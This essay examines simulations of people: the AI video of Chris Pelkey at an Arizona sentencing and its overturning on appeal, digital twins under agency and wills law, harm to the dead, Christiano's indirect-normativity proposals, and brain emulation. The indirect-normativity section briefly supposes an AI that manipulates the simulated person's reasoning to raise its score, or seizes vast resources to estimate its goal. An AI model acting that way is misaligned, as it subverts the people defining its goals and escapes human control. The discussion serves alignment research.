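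Martinson's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (2025) reports that nearly 50 people sent the judge written statements. Ten more spoke at the hearing on 1 May, and the video came last. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025) quotes the opening, in which the figure on screen introduced itself as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI". It told Horcasitas that in another life the two of them could probably have been friends, and that it believed in forgiveness. The video also included real footage of Pelkey.

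The judge, Todd Lang, said, "I loved that AI." He felt that it was genuine, and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" matched the character other speakers had described. He remarked that the family wanted the maximum sentence but that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for it. He then imposed the maximum. This was the standard term for the offence, 10.5 years, because the state had alleged no aggravating factors. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the appeal court's opinion at length, says prosecutors had asked for 9 years and the defence for 7. But an earlier report, ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*, put the sentence only one year above the prosecutors' request.

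It is odd that a message of forgiveness hurt Horcasitas, since evidence that Pelkey would have forgiven him was a reason for a shorter term. But the message also suggested that Pelkey was generous, and a judge who believes that may see his death as a greater loss.

### The appeal court's reasons

Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, told KVIA that nobody had warned the defence about the video. Lamm didn't object at the hearing, so the appeals court would step in only for a fundamental error, one serious enough to make the sentencing unfair. The docket in the Arizona Court of Appeals' *State v. Horcasitas* (2026) shows that the victims' family filed its own brief alongside the state's.

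The state argued that the video was reliable because it reflected what Wales believed her brother, Pelkey, would have said, the two had been close, and the message was consistent with something Pelkey had written, which his brother read in court. The state and the family also argued that the video was clearly Wales's work and no different from any other video at a sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

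On 30 September 2026 three judges upheld the conviction and sent the case back for a new sentence. They compared the video with photographs in *State v. Rose*, which the Arizona Supreme Court decided in 2013. Those photographs showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave, and that court had thought them close to the limit of what a sentencing hearing should allow. But they recorded a real moment, whereas the panel wrote that the video didn't reflect actual events and showed thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister".

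The panel's next reason was that the video made Pelkey himself seem to be speaking. When a sister says what she thinks her brother would have wanted, the judge hears her belief, which may be mistaken. The video "erases the interpretive distance" between that belief and the victim's own voice. It began with a disclosure that it was artificial, but it also included the claim that it was a true representation of who Pelkey was. "No disclaimer could cure that error," the judges wrote. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, reads this as a problem of attribution, since the video presented the sister's statements as coming directly from Pelkey. The court did not object to the real footage.

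The judges admitted that they couldn't tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but thought Lang's remarks showed that it had played some part. Wales told Gault that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, but Bot Mutiny points out that the excerpt in the opinion refers to it several times.

Wales accepts the ruling and says she is ready to read the same words herself. "Chris's sentiment does not change. The delivery method will," she told Gault. This may well be lawful, since the panel objected mainly to the attribution, and a sister reading her own script is clearly giving her own view. But her reading wouldn't record an actual event either, which suggests that the point about actual events is a weak argument on its own. In early October no date had been set for the new hearing. Lang is due to conduct it and will have to disregard a video he said he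 loved.

### The same statement from a model of Pelkey

Suppose Wales had instead fine-tuned a model on thousands of her brother's messages, asked it what he would say to the man who shot him, and played the answer in his voice.

The answer still wouldn't record anything Pelkey said, so the comparison with the photographs would count against it too. The remark about the sister's imaginings would need rewriting, because she wouldn't have written the words. But she would have chosen which messages to use, how to word the question and which answer to keep. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, and if the model forgave Horcasitas in only 30% of its answers, the chance of at least one forgiving answer in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A relative who kept trying until the answer sounded like Pelkey would be imagining him almost as freely as one who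 wrote a script.

A court could limit this by requiring the family to fix the question in advance and disclose every answer. It could also ask for the model to be tested on messages left out of its training. The test would show how well the model predicted Pelkey on everyday subjects, but it would be little help in judging whether he would have forgiven his killer, because he can't have left any evidence about that. The statement that Pelkey's brother read out was better evidence of Pelkey's character than either kind of video, because Pelkey wrote it.

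The argument about interpretive distance would be stronger against the model than it was against Wales. Lang could have asked her why she thought her brother would forgive, and she might have described an earlier quarrel her brother had let go. Nobody can usefully question a model this way, since it would only generate another answer. The distance would also be greater because the words would come partly from patterns in what strangers write about forgiveness.

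However, this objection applies to the face and voice, not to the prediction. Suppose an expert told the court that a model of Pelkey's messages had produced a forgiving statement in 70 of 100 attempts, and had correctly predicted his known views on other subjects 65% of the time. The judge would know he was hearing a forecast. He might reasonably give it no weight, but nobody would have attributed invented words to Pelkey.

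It is less clear whether a disclaimer could ever make a first-person video acceptable. The panel referred to the figure's claim to be a true representation, which a future video could omit. But Lang knew that the video was artificial and that the family had produced it, and he still called the forgiveness Pelkey's own. He is an experienced judge and he did this minutes after a disclaimer, so a more careful one probably wouldn't help much. Adding an accuracy rate might even make the problem worse by giving the judge a reason to trust the voice.

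Also, nobody can ratify the statement. In New York in 2025, according to KVIA, an appellate judge quickly stopped a plaintiff from letting an AI avatar argue his case, but that plaintiff was alive and could take over. Pelkey cannot object to the script, even if he would have hated it.

### Why an agent's power ends at death

Lang could weigh the statement, but the decision remained his. Letting a simulation sell a dead woman's house would be a larger step, because the simulation would be making the decision.

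The law doesn't usually let even a human agent act for someone who has died. A man named Rousmanier borrowed money and gave the lender, Hunt, a power of attorney to sell his shares in two ships if he didn't repay it. Rousmanier died in debt, and the case reached the United States Supreme Court in 1823. Chief Justice John Marshall held that the power ended when Rousmanier died, because an agent signs in the principal's name and can do only what the principal could do. Marshall thought it absurd for a dead man to execute a deed. The power survives if the agent owns an interest in the property itself, but Hunt had only a right to sell it. Modern law also protects an agent who acts before learning of the death. Otherwise the rule still holds, and even a durable power of attorney, which continues if the person loses the capacity to decide, ends when she dies.

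The rule makes sense because an agent acts under the principal's control, and a dead principal can't give instructions, notice a mistake or dismiss the agent. The principal's property has also begun to pass to other people, so an agent who kept spending it would be spending theirs.

Both reasons apply to a twin, and better technology doesn't weaken either. Suppose Helen, a bookseller, told everyone that her twin could speak for her on anything to do with the shop. The day after her death, the twin answers exactly as it did before, but nobody can now correct it, and the shop is passing to her heirs.

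### Wills and the signature they require

Helen can still control what happens to her property by making a will. England's Wills Act of 1837 requires a will to be in writing and signed by the person making it (the testator) and two witnesses. Most American states have similar rules, though some, including Arizona, also accept an unwitnessed will in the testator's handwriting.

In 1941 the American lawyers Ashbel Gulliver and Catherine Tilson explained what such rules are for. The ceremony shows that the testator was making a decision and not just talking. The document is evidence of what she decided, which matters because she can't be asked after her death. Witnesses may also protect her from someone pressuring her to sign. A twin trained on Helen's emails has none of these safeguards. It learns from the email in which she swore to leave her brother nothing as well as the one in which she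 forgave him, and its training doesn't teach it that only a signed decision counts.

Some courts have relaxed the formal requirements for wills. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Queensland accepted an unsent text message as the will of Mark Nichol. In it, he left his house and pension savings to his brother and nephew, and ended with the words "my will". The judge concluded that he had meant the message to be his will, and local law let her overlook the missing signatures. Despite its informality, Nichol wrote the message himself, about his own property, before he died. If a perfect simulation of him had composed the same message the day after his death, it would not have been a valid will.

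Helen might try to get around this with a clause that leaves her money to whomever her twin names after her death. American law lets a will refer to outside facts that have some significance apart from the will. She can leave money to whoever is managing the shop when she dies, because people hire managers for reasons unrelated to wills. But the twin's list of heirs would exist only to fill the gap in the will, so a court would probably treat it as an attempt to make a will without the required formalities.

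A safer plan is to give the choice to a person. Helen's niece could decide how to divide the money among Helen's grandchildren, and Helen could ask her to consult the twin first. A grandchild who thought the niece had abused her position could take her to court.

### What an executor may decide

An executor carries out a will by collecting the property, paying debts and taxes, and handing over what is left. She often has to make choices, such as whether to sell a shop this year or wait for a better price. But her authority comes from the will and the court, and she owes her duties to the people who will inherit. She isn't the dead person's agent, and she can't change the will to match what that person would want now.

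English courts have limited what executors can decide, even when the testator wanted to give them more freedom. Caleb Diplock left most of his fortune to whatever "charitable or benevolent" causes his executors selected. In 1944 the House of Lords held that the gift was void, because "benevolent" went beyond the legal meaning of charity and left the executors with a choice too vague for a court to supervise. One objection was that a man can't leave others to make his will for him. If executors Diplock had chosen himself couldn't make that choice for him, it is hard to see why a program should be able to.

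An executor could use a twin for more modest purposes, since it might help her find passwords or guess which cousin would like the piano. If the will left the matter to her discretion, she could take the twin's answer into account, as she would the informal letter of wishes that many people leave with their wills.

### A twin as evidence of what a will means

Wills are often unclear, and judges then look at the testator's circumstances to find out what she meant. In 1961 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the wills of a couple named Gibbs, who had left money to a "Robert J. Krause" and given his address. That man was a stranger to them, but a Robert W. Krause had worked for Mr Gibbs for about thirty years, and the court decided that the money was for him.

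Suppose Helen's will leaves "my books" to her niece. She owned 900 books at home and 14,000 in the shop. A digital twin trained on her letters answers that she meant only the books at home.

The twin's answer is at most an opinion about Helen's usage, of the kind an expert on her letters might give. It isn't her statement, because the twin produced it after her death. If the twin bases its answer on forty letters in which she wrote "my books" for her own library and "the stock" for the shop's, the judge should read the letters. Used this way, the twin is the patient preference retriever that Marchegiani proposed for hospitals. It suits this setting better, because a will's meaning depends on how the testator used words, and Helen's letters contain many examples.

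A prediction could still help if the letters were too many or too mixed for anyone to read with confidence. The lawyers could test the twin by picking fifty passages where the context makes Helen's meaning plain, removing the context, and seeing how often the twin interpreted the words correctly. A good score would justify giving its prediction some weight, provided that a model without Helen's letters did clearly worse on the same test.

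The twin can't override a clear clause in the will, however accurate it is. If the will says "all the books in my shop" and the twin reports that Helen had come to regret this, she would still have had to sign a change to the will. Some American states let judges correct a mistake in a will on clear and convincing evidence, but only a mistake in how the will expressed her intention when she made it. They can't rewrite it to reflect a later change of heart that she never put into effect.

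### Commercial simulations and Haneman's right of deletion

Most simulations of the dead have no legal purpose. At the funeral of Marina Smith, a British Holocaust educator who died in 2022, mourners could ask her questions on a screen. She had recorded her answers beforehand, and software from the company StoryFile picked the clip that best fitted each question. The software might choose badly, but every sentence was hers. In 2020, Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian, gave a chatbot some old messages from his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died eight years earlier. The chatbot used GPT-3 to write new sentences in her style. He knew it was a chatbot, and it comforted him. Neither simulation was used to make a decision in anyone's name, but only Smith had agreed to answer questions after her death.

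In "The Law of Digital Resurrection" (2025), the legal scholar Victoria Haneman argues that people who don't want to be simulated after death have little protection, because the dead have few privacy rights and a will can't easily forbid a simulation. She thinks existing law probably deals well enough with unauthorised commercial uses. For other uses, she proposes a right to have the dead person's data deleted, rather than a power to control through a will what others make from it.

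One advantage of her proposal is that nobody has to judge whether a particular simulation is faithful or disrespectful. It also fits the law, which has long let people decide what happens to their property after death but given them much less control over how others remember them. Deletion works best against a twin that needs a large archive held by one company. It works less well against relatives, since Wales needed a picture of her brother, a sample of his voice and her own script, and most families have the first two on their phones. Friends would also keep their copies of his messages.

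If Helen's letters are deleted in the week after her funeral, nobody, including the executor, can use them to find out which books she meant.

### Whether the dead have interests

The video may have wronged Pelkey if he would never have forgiven Horcasitas, but philosophers disagree about whether the dead can be wronged. The appeal court didn't have to decide that question, because it vacated the sentence for being unfair to Horcasitas.

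In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American philosopher of law Joel Feinberg argued that a person's interests can survive his death. He held that you have an interest in something if you stand to gain or lose by what happens to it, and that you can lose without knowing. If someone spreads a vicious lie about you in a distant town, it harms your interest in your reputation even if you never hear of it. Feinberg held that the same lie can also harm you if someone tells it after you die.

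The difficulty is that a dead man is no longer there to suffer a loss. In "The Misfortunes of the Dead", also from 1984, George Pitcher answered that the victim is the living person the dead man once was, and Feinberg adopted this answer. Pitcher compared this with a president whose successor is in office when the world blows up. The explosion makes it true that the earlier president was the second-to-last throughout his term, although nobody knew it then. It doesn't change him retroactively. Similarly, the destruction of someone's life's work after his death makes it true that he spent all those years working for something that would fail.

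Ernest Partridge rejected posthumous interests in "Posthumous Interests and Posthumous Respect" (1981). He argued that an interest has to matter to somebody, and that nothing matters to a person after death. He still thought we should keep promises to the dead, because living people care about what happens after they die and want to be able to rely on each other. Joan Callahan came to a similar view in "On Harming the Dead" (1987). She thought we feel that we can harm the dead because we picture them as they were when alive, and that the real reasons for carrying out a will are different ones, such as what we owe the heirs.

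The agreement that Daniel Dennett's model would not outlive him shows where the two sides differ. If the team had secretly kept it running, Feinberg and Pitcher could say that this harmed Dennett, who had been concerned about counterfeit people while he was alive. Partridge and Callahan would say that it did not harm him but was still wrong, because other philosophers will stop contributing their work to such experiments if researchers break these agreements.

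Pitcher's view seems closer to what people care about when they ask for such a promise. Dennett presumably wanted the deletion for its own sake, not to maintain confidence in research agreements. But Pitcher's view implies that an event after a man's death can make him worse off for decades of his life, even if everything appears to go well during them. Anyone who finds that unbelievable can still defend almost all the same duties on Partridge's grounds.

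### New choices in a dead person's name

Five years after Helen's death, a chain offers to turn her shop into a café with a few shelves of second-hand novels. She never considered anything like it, but her twin says she would accept.

On Feinberg's and Pitcher's view, the sale could be good or bad for Helen, depending on what she cared about in life. If she wanted above all to keep a place in the town where people could sit and read, the café may serve that interest, and the twin might notice this before her niece did. But the twin can't give Helen a new interest, because she died five years ago. If it develops a taste for cafés from later training data, that taste belongs only to the twin. A choice made in Helen's name might also harm her if she disliked other people speaking for her, even if they predicted her correctly.

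Having interests is also different from having the power to decide. A baby has interests but can't sell a house, so the law appoints someone to look after those interests. If the dead have interests too, the sensible conclusion is that executors and trustees should take them seriously. It doesn't follow that a program imitating the dead should replace the executors and trustees.

Partridge's and Callahan's view protects Helen less but could allow the twin more authority. If the rules about the dead exist for the sake of the living, and living people strongly want to leave a twin in charge, a legislature could allow it, much as it allows wills. The twin's accuracy would then matter mainly because people would want to rely on it when planning their affairs. The legislature would also have to consider everyone who lived under the twin's decisions. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789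 that the earth belongs to the living, and that the dead have neither powers nor rights over it. The common law was less strict and traditionally let people tie up their property for roughly a lifetime plus 21 years, although many American states have since loosened or dropped that limit.

One argument for such limits is that the dead can't foresee how things will change. A twin partly solves this problem, because someone can tell it about the café. But the shop's workers would still have to live with a choice made by a twin that won't have to work there, and whose original can't be persuaded, embarrassed or outvoted.

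If Helen wants her twin to be useful after her death, her will could ask her executor to consult it while settling the estate and leave the niece free to ignore it. Most estates take a year or two to settle. The executor could keep the letters until nobody disputes what "my books" meant, and then delete them along with the twin.

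## A simulated person asked to decide what an AI should value

Helen's executor can listen to the twin and then do something else. Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) describes an AI that could not do this, because its goal would be whatever a simulated person concluded after thinking for a very long time. Christiano wrote most of the essay while visiting Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He later ran the OpenAI team that tried to make language models do what people want (Filan, 2021).

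### Why the goal is indirect

The proposal responds to the worry that a very capable AI might pursue its goal exactly as written, mistakes included. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue that human values are too complex to specify easily. They recommend starting from theories of ideal preference, which concern what people would want under better conditions.

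Winning a chess game is a direct goal, because a program can check the board. Arbital's *Object-level vs. indirect goals* contrasts such goals with "Observe Alice, model what she wants, then do that." The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this second approach indirect normativity when it is applied to an AI's values.

However, watching Alice isn't enough to tell what she wants. If she loses at chess, she may want to win but play badly, or want to lose and be good at losing, and her moves fit both explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. Christiano's definition avoids the problem because it never infers what a person wants from what she does. It needs only a model that behaves as she would, which then outputs its own conclusion about what the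 AI should value.

If we asked the real person now, she would have to answer with the knowledge and time she has, and a powerful AI might act on her mistakes in ways that can't be undone. Christiano thought people facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on avoiding it and leave as much of the philosophy as they can to someone with more time.

### The person, the room and the number

The definition begins with a record of what one person saw and how she responded while shut in a controlled setting. The model of her is the simplest (roughly, the shortest) program consistent with that record. The hope is that, if the record is rich enough, such a program must capture how she thinks and so predict how she would respond to things she never saw.

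Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already warned that the shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour might describe the whole universe, without isolating anything about that person. He later said that the controlled setting had never really been necessary.

The definition then places the modelled person in an imaginary environment. Because nobody has to build it, it can include enormously powerful computers and as much time as she needs. She could do research, run programs or, if she thought it safe, design advisers cleverer than herself.

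At the end she outputs a single number, *U*, and the AI follows one rule:

choose the action that gives *U* the highest expected value

*U* can depend on what the AI does because the simulated person can write a program that works out how the AI acts in the real world and scores the result. But an AI seeking a high score might look for ways to influence her thinking instead of improving the world, so she would need to settle what matters before using any model of the AI in her calculations.

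No computer could run the whole process, but an AI could know something about the result without computing it. The product of 7,919 and 104,729, for example, must be odd because both numbers are odd. An AI could predict that the simulated person wouldn't want everyone dead, even if it had no idea what she would conclude about harder questions. It could learn more by watching people or asking them, and would meanwhile have a reason to keep them safe. But it might decide that it needed a better estimate of *U*, and take over a great deal of the world's resources to compute one. If it simulated her in detail, it would also matter whether she could suffer.

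Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal to meet what he called the "not terrible" bar, meaning that it wouldn't obviously lead to disaster if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution, and he advised against giving an AI these values. The precision was useful because critics could point to the step that failed.

### After a thousand years

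Suppose a woman named Nora volunteers to be simulated, and her simulation thinks for a thousand years and reaches a conclusion she finds appalling. Her reaction may be only weak evidence that the conclusion is wrong. At ten she would have rejected many things she believes now, and the simulation has had far longer to look for errors.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) gives several cases in which it seems right to defer to a better-informed self. In one, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is actually an unconscious robot. If he knew this, he would stop caring about it in that way. Few people would say that his present wish should take priority.

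Alfred, though, has only made a factual mistake, and correcting it doesn't change his values. Carlsmith points out that reflection is usually harder, because people's values conflict and they have to settle which ones to keep. He imagines a successor of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny machines. The machines run a computation that no human could understand and that probably isn't conscious. The present Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies, but his successor tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or has become an alien that happens to descend from him.

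Some ideas might also change Nora without giving her any reason she would accept beforehand. Carlsmith's example is a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. A reader would say afterwards that it had opened her eyes, while her earlier self would call it brainwashing. A participant in the online discussion *An argument against indirect normativity* conceded a related weakness involving "basilisks", ideas that are dangerous merely to think about. Nora's simulation would have a thousand years of reading in which to come across one.

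Solitude could help or hurt the simulated Nora's judgment. In *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a discussion of a rival design, one commenter preferred Christiano's because it assumes less about the nature of ethics. The commenter also suspected that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings, especially on the contests for status they take part in. The simulated Nora no longer has to impress her friends, but she also has no one to tell her if she is becoming strange.

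The simulated Nora's verdict would be accurate in one sense, since the AI's goal is by definition whatever she concludes. But it would be the view the real Nora would hold after a millennium she never lived through. Nora could authorise it in advance by volunteering, although she would be agreeing to a conclusion she couldn't foresee. Other people, who would also have to live with the AI, haven't appointed her to decide for them.

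### Two procedures and one question

The simulation's answer may also depend on how someone arranged the thousand years. Suppose Nora's question is whether an AI should aim for a vast population with lives barely worth living rather than a much smaller one with excellent lives. An argument adapted from Derek Parfit makes this question hard to answer.

Suppose a world has 10 billion people whose lives score 90 on a scale of wellbeing, where anything above zero is worth living. Nora thinks adding 10 billion others at 40, without affecting the first group, makes the world better, since the new people are glad to exist and nobody has lost anything. She thinks it would be better still if all 20 billion scored 70, since the average would rise from 65 and everyone would be equal. Repeating these two steps eventually leads to an immense population with scores just above zero. If each step is an improvement,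 the last world must be better than the first, but Nora is sure it is worse, so she has to give up at least one of these beliefs.

One procedure starts with argument. Copies of Nora examine each of her beliefs separately and drop the one they trust least, which is her dislike of the final world, because they think nobody can really picture trillions of lives. They conclude that the AI should aim for the vast population. Later they live through sample lives from both worlds and greatly prefer the excellent ones, but they think this is because no sample can convey the numbers.

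In the other procedure, the simulated Nora spends a century living sample lives before she reads any theory, and becomes certain that the final world would be a terrible loss. When she then reads the argument, she takes it as proof that adding happy people doesn't always make the world better, and concludes that the AI should not aim for the vast population.

By the end, both versions have lived the same lives and read the same arguments, only in a different order, and neither has made a mistake in logic. Carlsmith thinks order could affect the answer even with full information, though nobody knows how often it would. Nora might reach the same answer by every sensible route.

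### What could choose between the answers

On factual questions, we could compare the two procedures by how well they predict. Carlsmith discusses a similar suggestion, to use whatever standards of reasoning work in fields such as physics, including a preference for simple theories. That might favour the first procedure. But he is examining the view that a person's values are whatever ideal reflection would produce, and on that view there is no independent truth that a preference for simplicity could help us find. If there is an independent moral truth, one procedure may well be better at finding it, but nobody has a list of correct answers to test them on.

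Asking each version whether it trusts its own procedure doesn't help, because both will say yes. Carlsmith observes that someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might also regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. Putting both versions on a committee doesn't help either, because somebody has to choose the voting rule. Another thousand years of checking would need its own procedure, and Carlsmith finds no natural place to stop adding checks.

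A theory of wisdom could in principle settle this. In *Constructivism and Wise Judgment*, Tiberius treats correct judgments about what we have most reason to do as the results of a process that depends on practical wisdom, but she says that a comprehensive account of wisdom isn't available yet. Even if we had one, the answer would depend heavily on its details. If it included the claim that wise people distrust their intuitions about large numbers, it would settle Nora's question in favour of the vast population, and whoever wrote that claim would really be making the decision.

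Agreement among different versions of a person is the most useful guide left. Carlsmith doubts that many plausible versions of himself would want to torture cats or devote their resources to eating bricks, and he can rely on that agreement without choosing between the versions. An AI could likewise treat a conclusion as firm if many different procedures reached it. The procedures would not agree on the question of the vast population, so the AI would have to leave it open.

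Carlsmith ends by treating idealised selves as advisers, whom a person can choose to follow or not. He admits that this has problems too, since the person may be torn about which procedure to trust, and may choose badly. Still, if the living Nora hears both simulations' arguments and decides, the decision is hers in a way that neither simulation's verdict was.

Under Christiano's scheme, the simulated Nora doesn't have to answer every moral question herself. She could tell the AI to ask people when the time comes. Christiano later recommended such indirect instructions, partly because small errors in the model of a person would then do less damage. This approach would work only if, after a thousand years, she still thought that living people should make the final decision.

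### Later versions of the idea

Christiano has since named two faults in the 2012 definition. An AI could be capable enough to gain power and still be unable to reason about a definition so abstract. And the imagined thinker's life would be so unlike any real life that she might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

His replacement, part of a report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, starts with someone living now. She passes the judgment to a person in a possible near future, whom the AI is protecting, and that person can pass it on again. Ideally each of them leads an ordinary life and says only what she wants her own future to look like. The AI has to predict their answers, but these predictions are closer to ones it would need to make anyway.

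This deals with part of the problem of authority, because each person in the chain chooses the next. But the first person has approved only the first step, and a long series of small changes can end far from where it began. Christiano also noticed that people late in the chain have a conflict of interest. One of them may realise that an early decision was a mistake, but if she says so, the AI may steer towards a different future in which she never exists.

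Orthogonal, a research organisation, has stayed closer to the original plan. It wants to write a formal goal that would lead to a good world and then build an AI that pursues it. Its leading candidate for this goal is defined by the answer a person would have given if someone had sent her a different question.

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano describes something more like a digital twin that directs a machine. A program, *J*, predicts one person's answer to any question, including what the machine should do next. Its target is the answer she would give after a few days' work, during which she could consult *J* about any other question. Write *R*[*J*] for the answers she would reach with that help. *J* represents her considered judgment if

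*J* = *R*[*J*]

so that further thought, with *J* to help, would leave its answers unchanged. To find out whether White can win from some position in chess, for instance, she could ask *J* about the position after each possible move. *J*'s answers to those questions would rest on the positions after them, and so on to checkmate.

A set of answers can pass this test and still be bad. Christiano imagines an answer that persuades whoever reads it to give the same answer to every other question. It would satisfy the equation, much as the person brainwashed into loving paperclips approves of the brainwashing. He thinks this extreme case is unlikely and expects enough scrutiny to catch such failures. He also concedes that a four-year-old's considered judgment about economics would be no better than her first reaction, and that adults may have similar limits they can't see.

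Unlike the thinker of 2012, the person in this scheme is alive and still working. The machine actually asks her 1% of the time and uses the prediction otherwise, and her real answers go into the record that *J* learns from. The questions used for these checks have to resemble the ones the machine really faces, because otherwise *J* could do well on meaningless test questions and still fail on all the important ones.

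Christiano assumes an extremely good predictor. Today's twins fall far short of that because they miss most of what is distinctive about a person. Habermolt's agents already do something similar but more limited. Each works from notes on one user's opinions, and it only writes and ranks statements. Even with a much better predictor, random checks would miss a lot. If a certain kind of question comes up 50 times, the chance that none of them reaches her is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The machine could keep the random checks and also send her every question on which different ways of reflecting give different answers, as they did for Nora.

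## Brain emulations and the claims of a copied person

A brain emulation would be a computer model that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain, so it would arrive at answers the way that person does. The digital twins now in use, by contrast, imitate what people say. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but if any simulation could speak for a person by being the same person, it would be a brain emulation. A program that could think as a particular person does for a thousand years might also have experiences of its own, and switching it off would then be a serious matter.

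### What an emulation would copy

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches its target's outputs by whatever means. It calls the model an emulation only if it does so through the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If a reader asks the model about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably invent a plausible one. An emulation of the writer would either have the memory or report that it had none. By this definition, all digital twins in use today are simulations.

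To make an emulation, researchers would record activity in the person's living brain. After the person died, they would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software would trace each neuron from slice to slice, and people would correct its mistakes. This would produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The researchers would then build a model from the map, adjust it until its activity matched the recordings, and connect it to a real or virtual body. Experts disagree about how much detail the model would need. It might have to include hormones, non-neuronal cells or even individual molecules.

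Zanichelli and colleagues describe how far this work had got by late 2025:

| Animal | Wiring map | What the models do |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete maps | Reproduce basic behaviours in a virtual body |
| Fruit fly | Complete brains of both sexes | Predict some responses in feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain scanned, corrections under way | Reproduce some eye movements and reactions to motion |
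| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 120,000 neurons | Imitate pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 104 neurons fully checked | Run simplified networks approaching brain size, to test computers |

Scans of a whole human brain would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives.

In March 2026, The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the start-up Eon Systems had connected a model of a fruit fly's brain to a virtual body. The model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns what the virtual fly tastes or touches into activity in sensory neurons, calculates the brain's response, and uses a few output neurons to steer the body. The fly walks to a slice of banana, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, and eats.

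Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs, and the engineers set by hand how strongly the brain's signals affect the body. The simulated vision hardly influences what the fly does, and hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing.

In September, Google and the research institute HHMI Janelia released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Together these contain more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Videos of fly brains playing computer games soon appeared. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind them and found that most did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber video said that the fly had learned a single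 track, and it made little use of its vision. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly and that these virtual brains are not conscious.

He also explains that a wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay. The basic model Eon built on gives every neuron the same properties. This works for some simple behaviours because one fly's wiring is much like another's, but learning matters more in a mammal's cortex. A person's memories and opinions presumably depend on the details for which the fly models use a single guess, so even with an excellent virtual fly, researchers would still be some way from copying a particular person.

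### Whether the copy would be someone

Suppose engineers eventually overcome these obstacles and emulate Marta, a 58-year-old architect. The emulation would be a moral patient if its interests mattered morally for its own sake, as hers do. Most of the disagreement is about whether it would be conscious.

*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) quotes Tyler Bancroft's argument that we must take seriously the possibility of a conscious simulation. Bancroft says neuroscientists generally accept that the brain produces consciousness. On this argument, brain cells obey the laws of physics, so mathematics can describe them as precisely as we like, and a computer can solve the equations.

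The philosopher John Searle made the standard objection in 1980, that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, reply that thinking is more like arithmetic than like rain, and a simulated sum is a real sum. The dispute is then about whether experience is more like rain or arithmetic, which Bancroft's argument doesn't settle.

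In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) imagine a surgeon replacing a damaged part of a woman's brain with an artificial part that contributes identically to her psychology. They argue that she would keep all her rights, as she would with an artificial leg. The surgeon could repeat the operation until nothing biological was left, and the result would be an artificial being with the same rights as a human.

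This assumes that the parts preserve her experience as well as her behaviour. David Chalmers argued in 1995 that they would. If her experience faded as chips replaced neurons, at some stage Marta would see a washed-out red but sincerely report a bright one, even though her reasoning was sound. If her experience vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would take her from a full mental life to none. Chalmers found both outcomes implausible.

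Someone could accept this and still doubt the emulation. After the operations, Marta has a physical part for each neuron, connected as the neurons were. In an emulation, a few processors may take turns calculating what millions of neurons would do. According to neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, so an ordinary computer running Marta's emulation would have almost none. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, reject the theory because it lets consciousness vary independently of the psychological abilities that go with it.

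Other critics think consciousness requires biology. Chomanski cites Eric Mandelbaum's suggestion that consciousness might arise from the way neurons convert signals between electrical and chemical form. If so, engineers would have to copy the brain in far finer detail than they plan to, and even then a software copy might not be conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive and on the body's constant work to stay alive. These views may be right, but a faithful emulation of Marta would still insist that it was conscious, and its claim would come from a copy of the same chain of causes that leads Marta to say she is conscious. Anyone who believes her and not the emulation has to explain why those causes produce a true claim only in her case.

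Schwitzgebel and Garza's main argument puts the burden in the same place. If one being deserves less moral consideration than another, there must be a relevant difference between them. They think only psychological and social differences are relevant, so being made of silicon matters only if it changes how a being thinks, feels or relates to others. They conclude that some possible AIs would deserve consideration similar to ours because they would not differ from us in any relevant way. This conclusion is deliberately weak and does not show that Marta's emulation would be one of those AIs. A critic such as Seth would name consciousness as the relevant difference.

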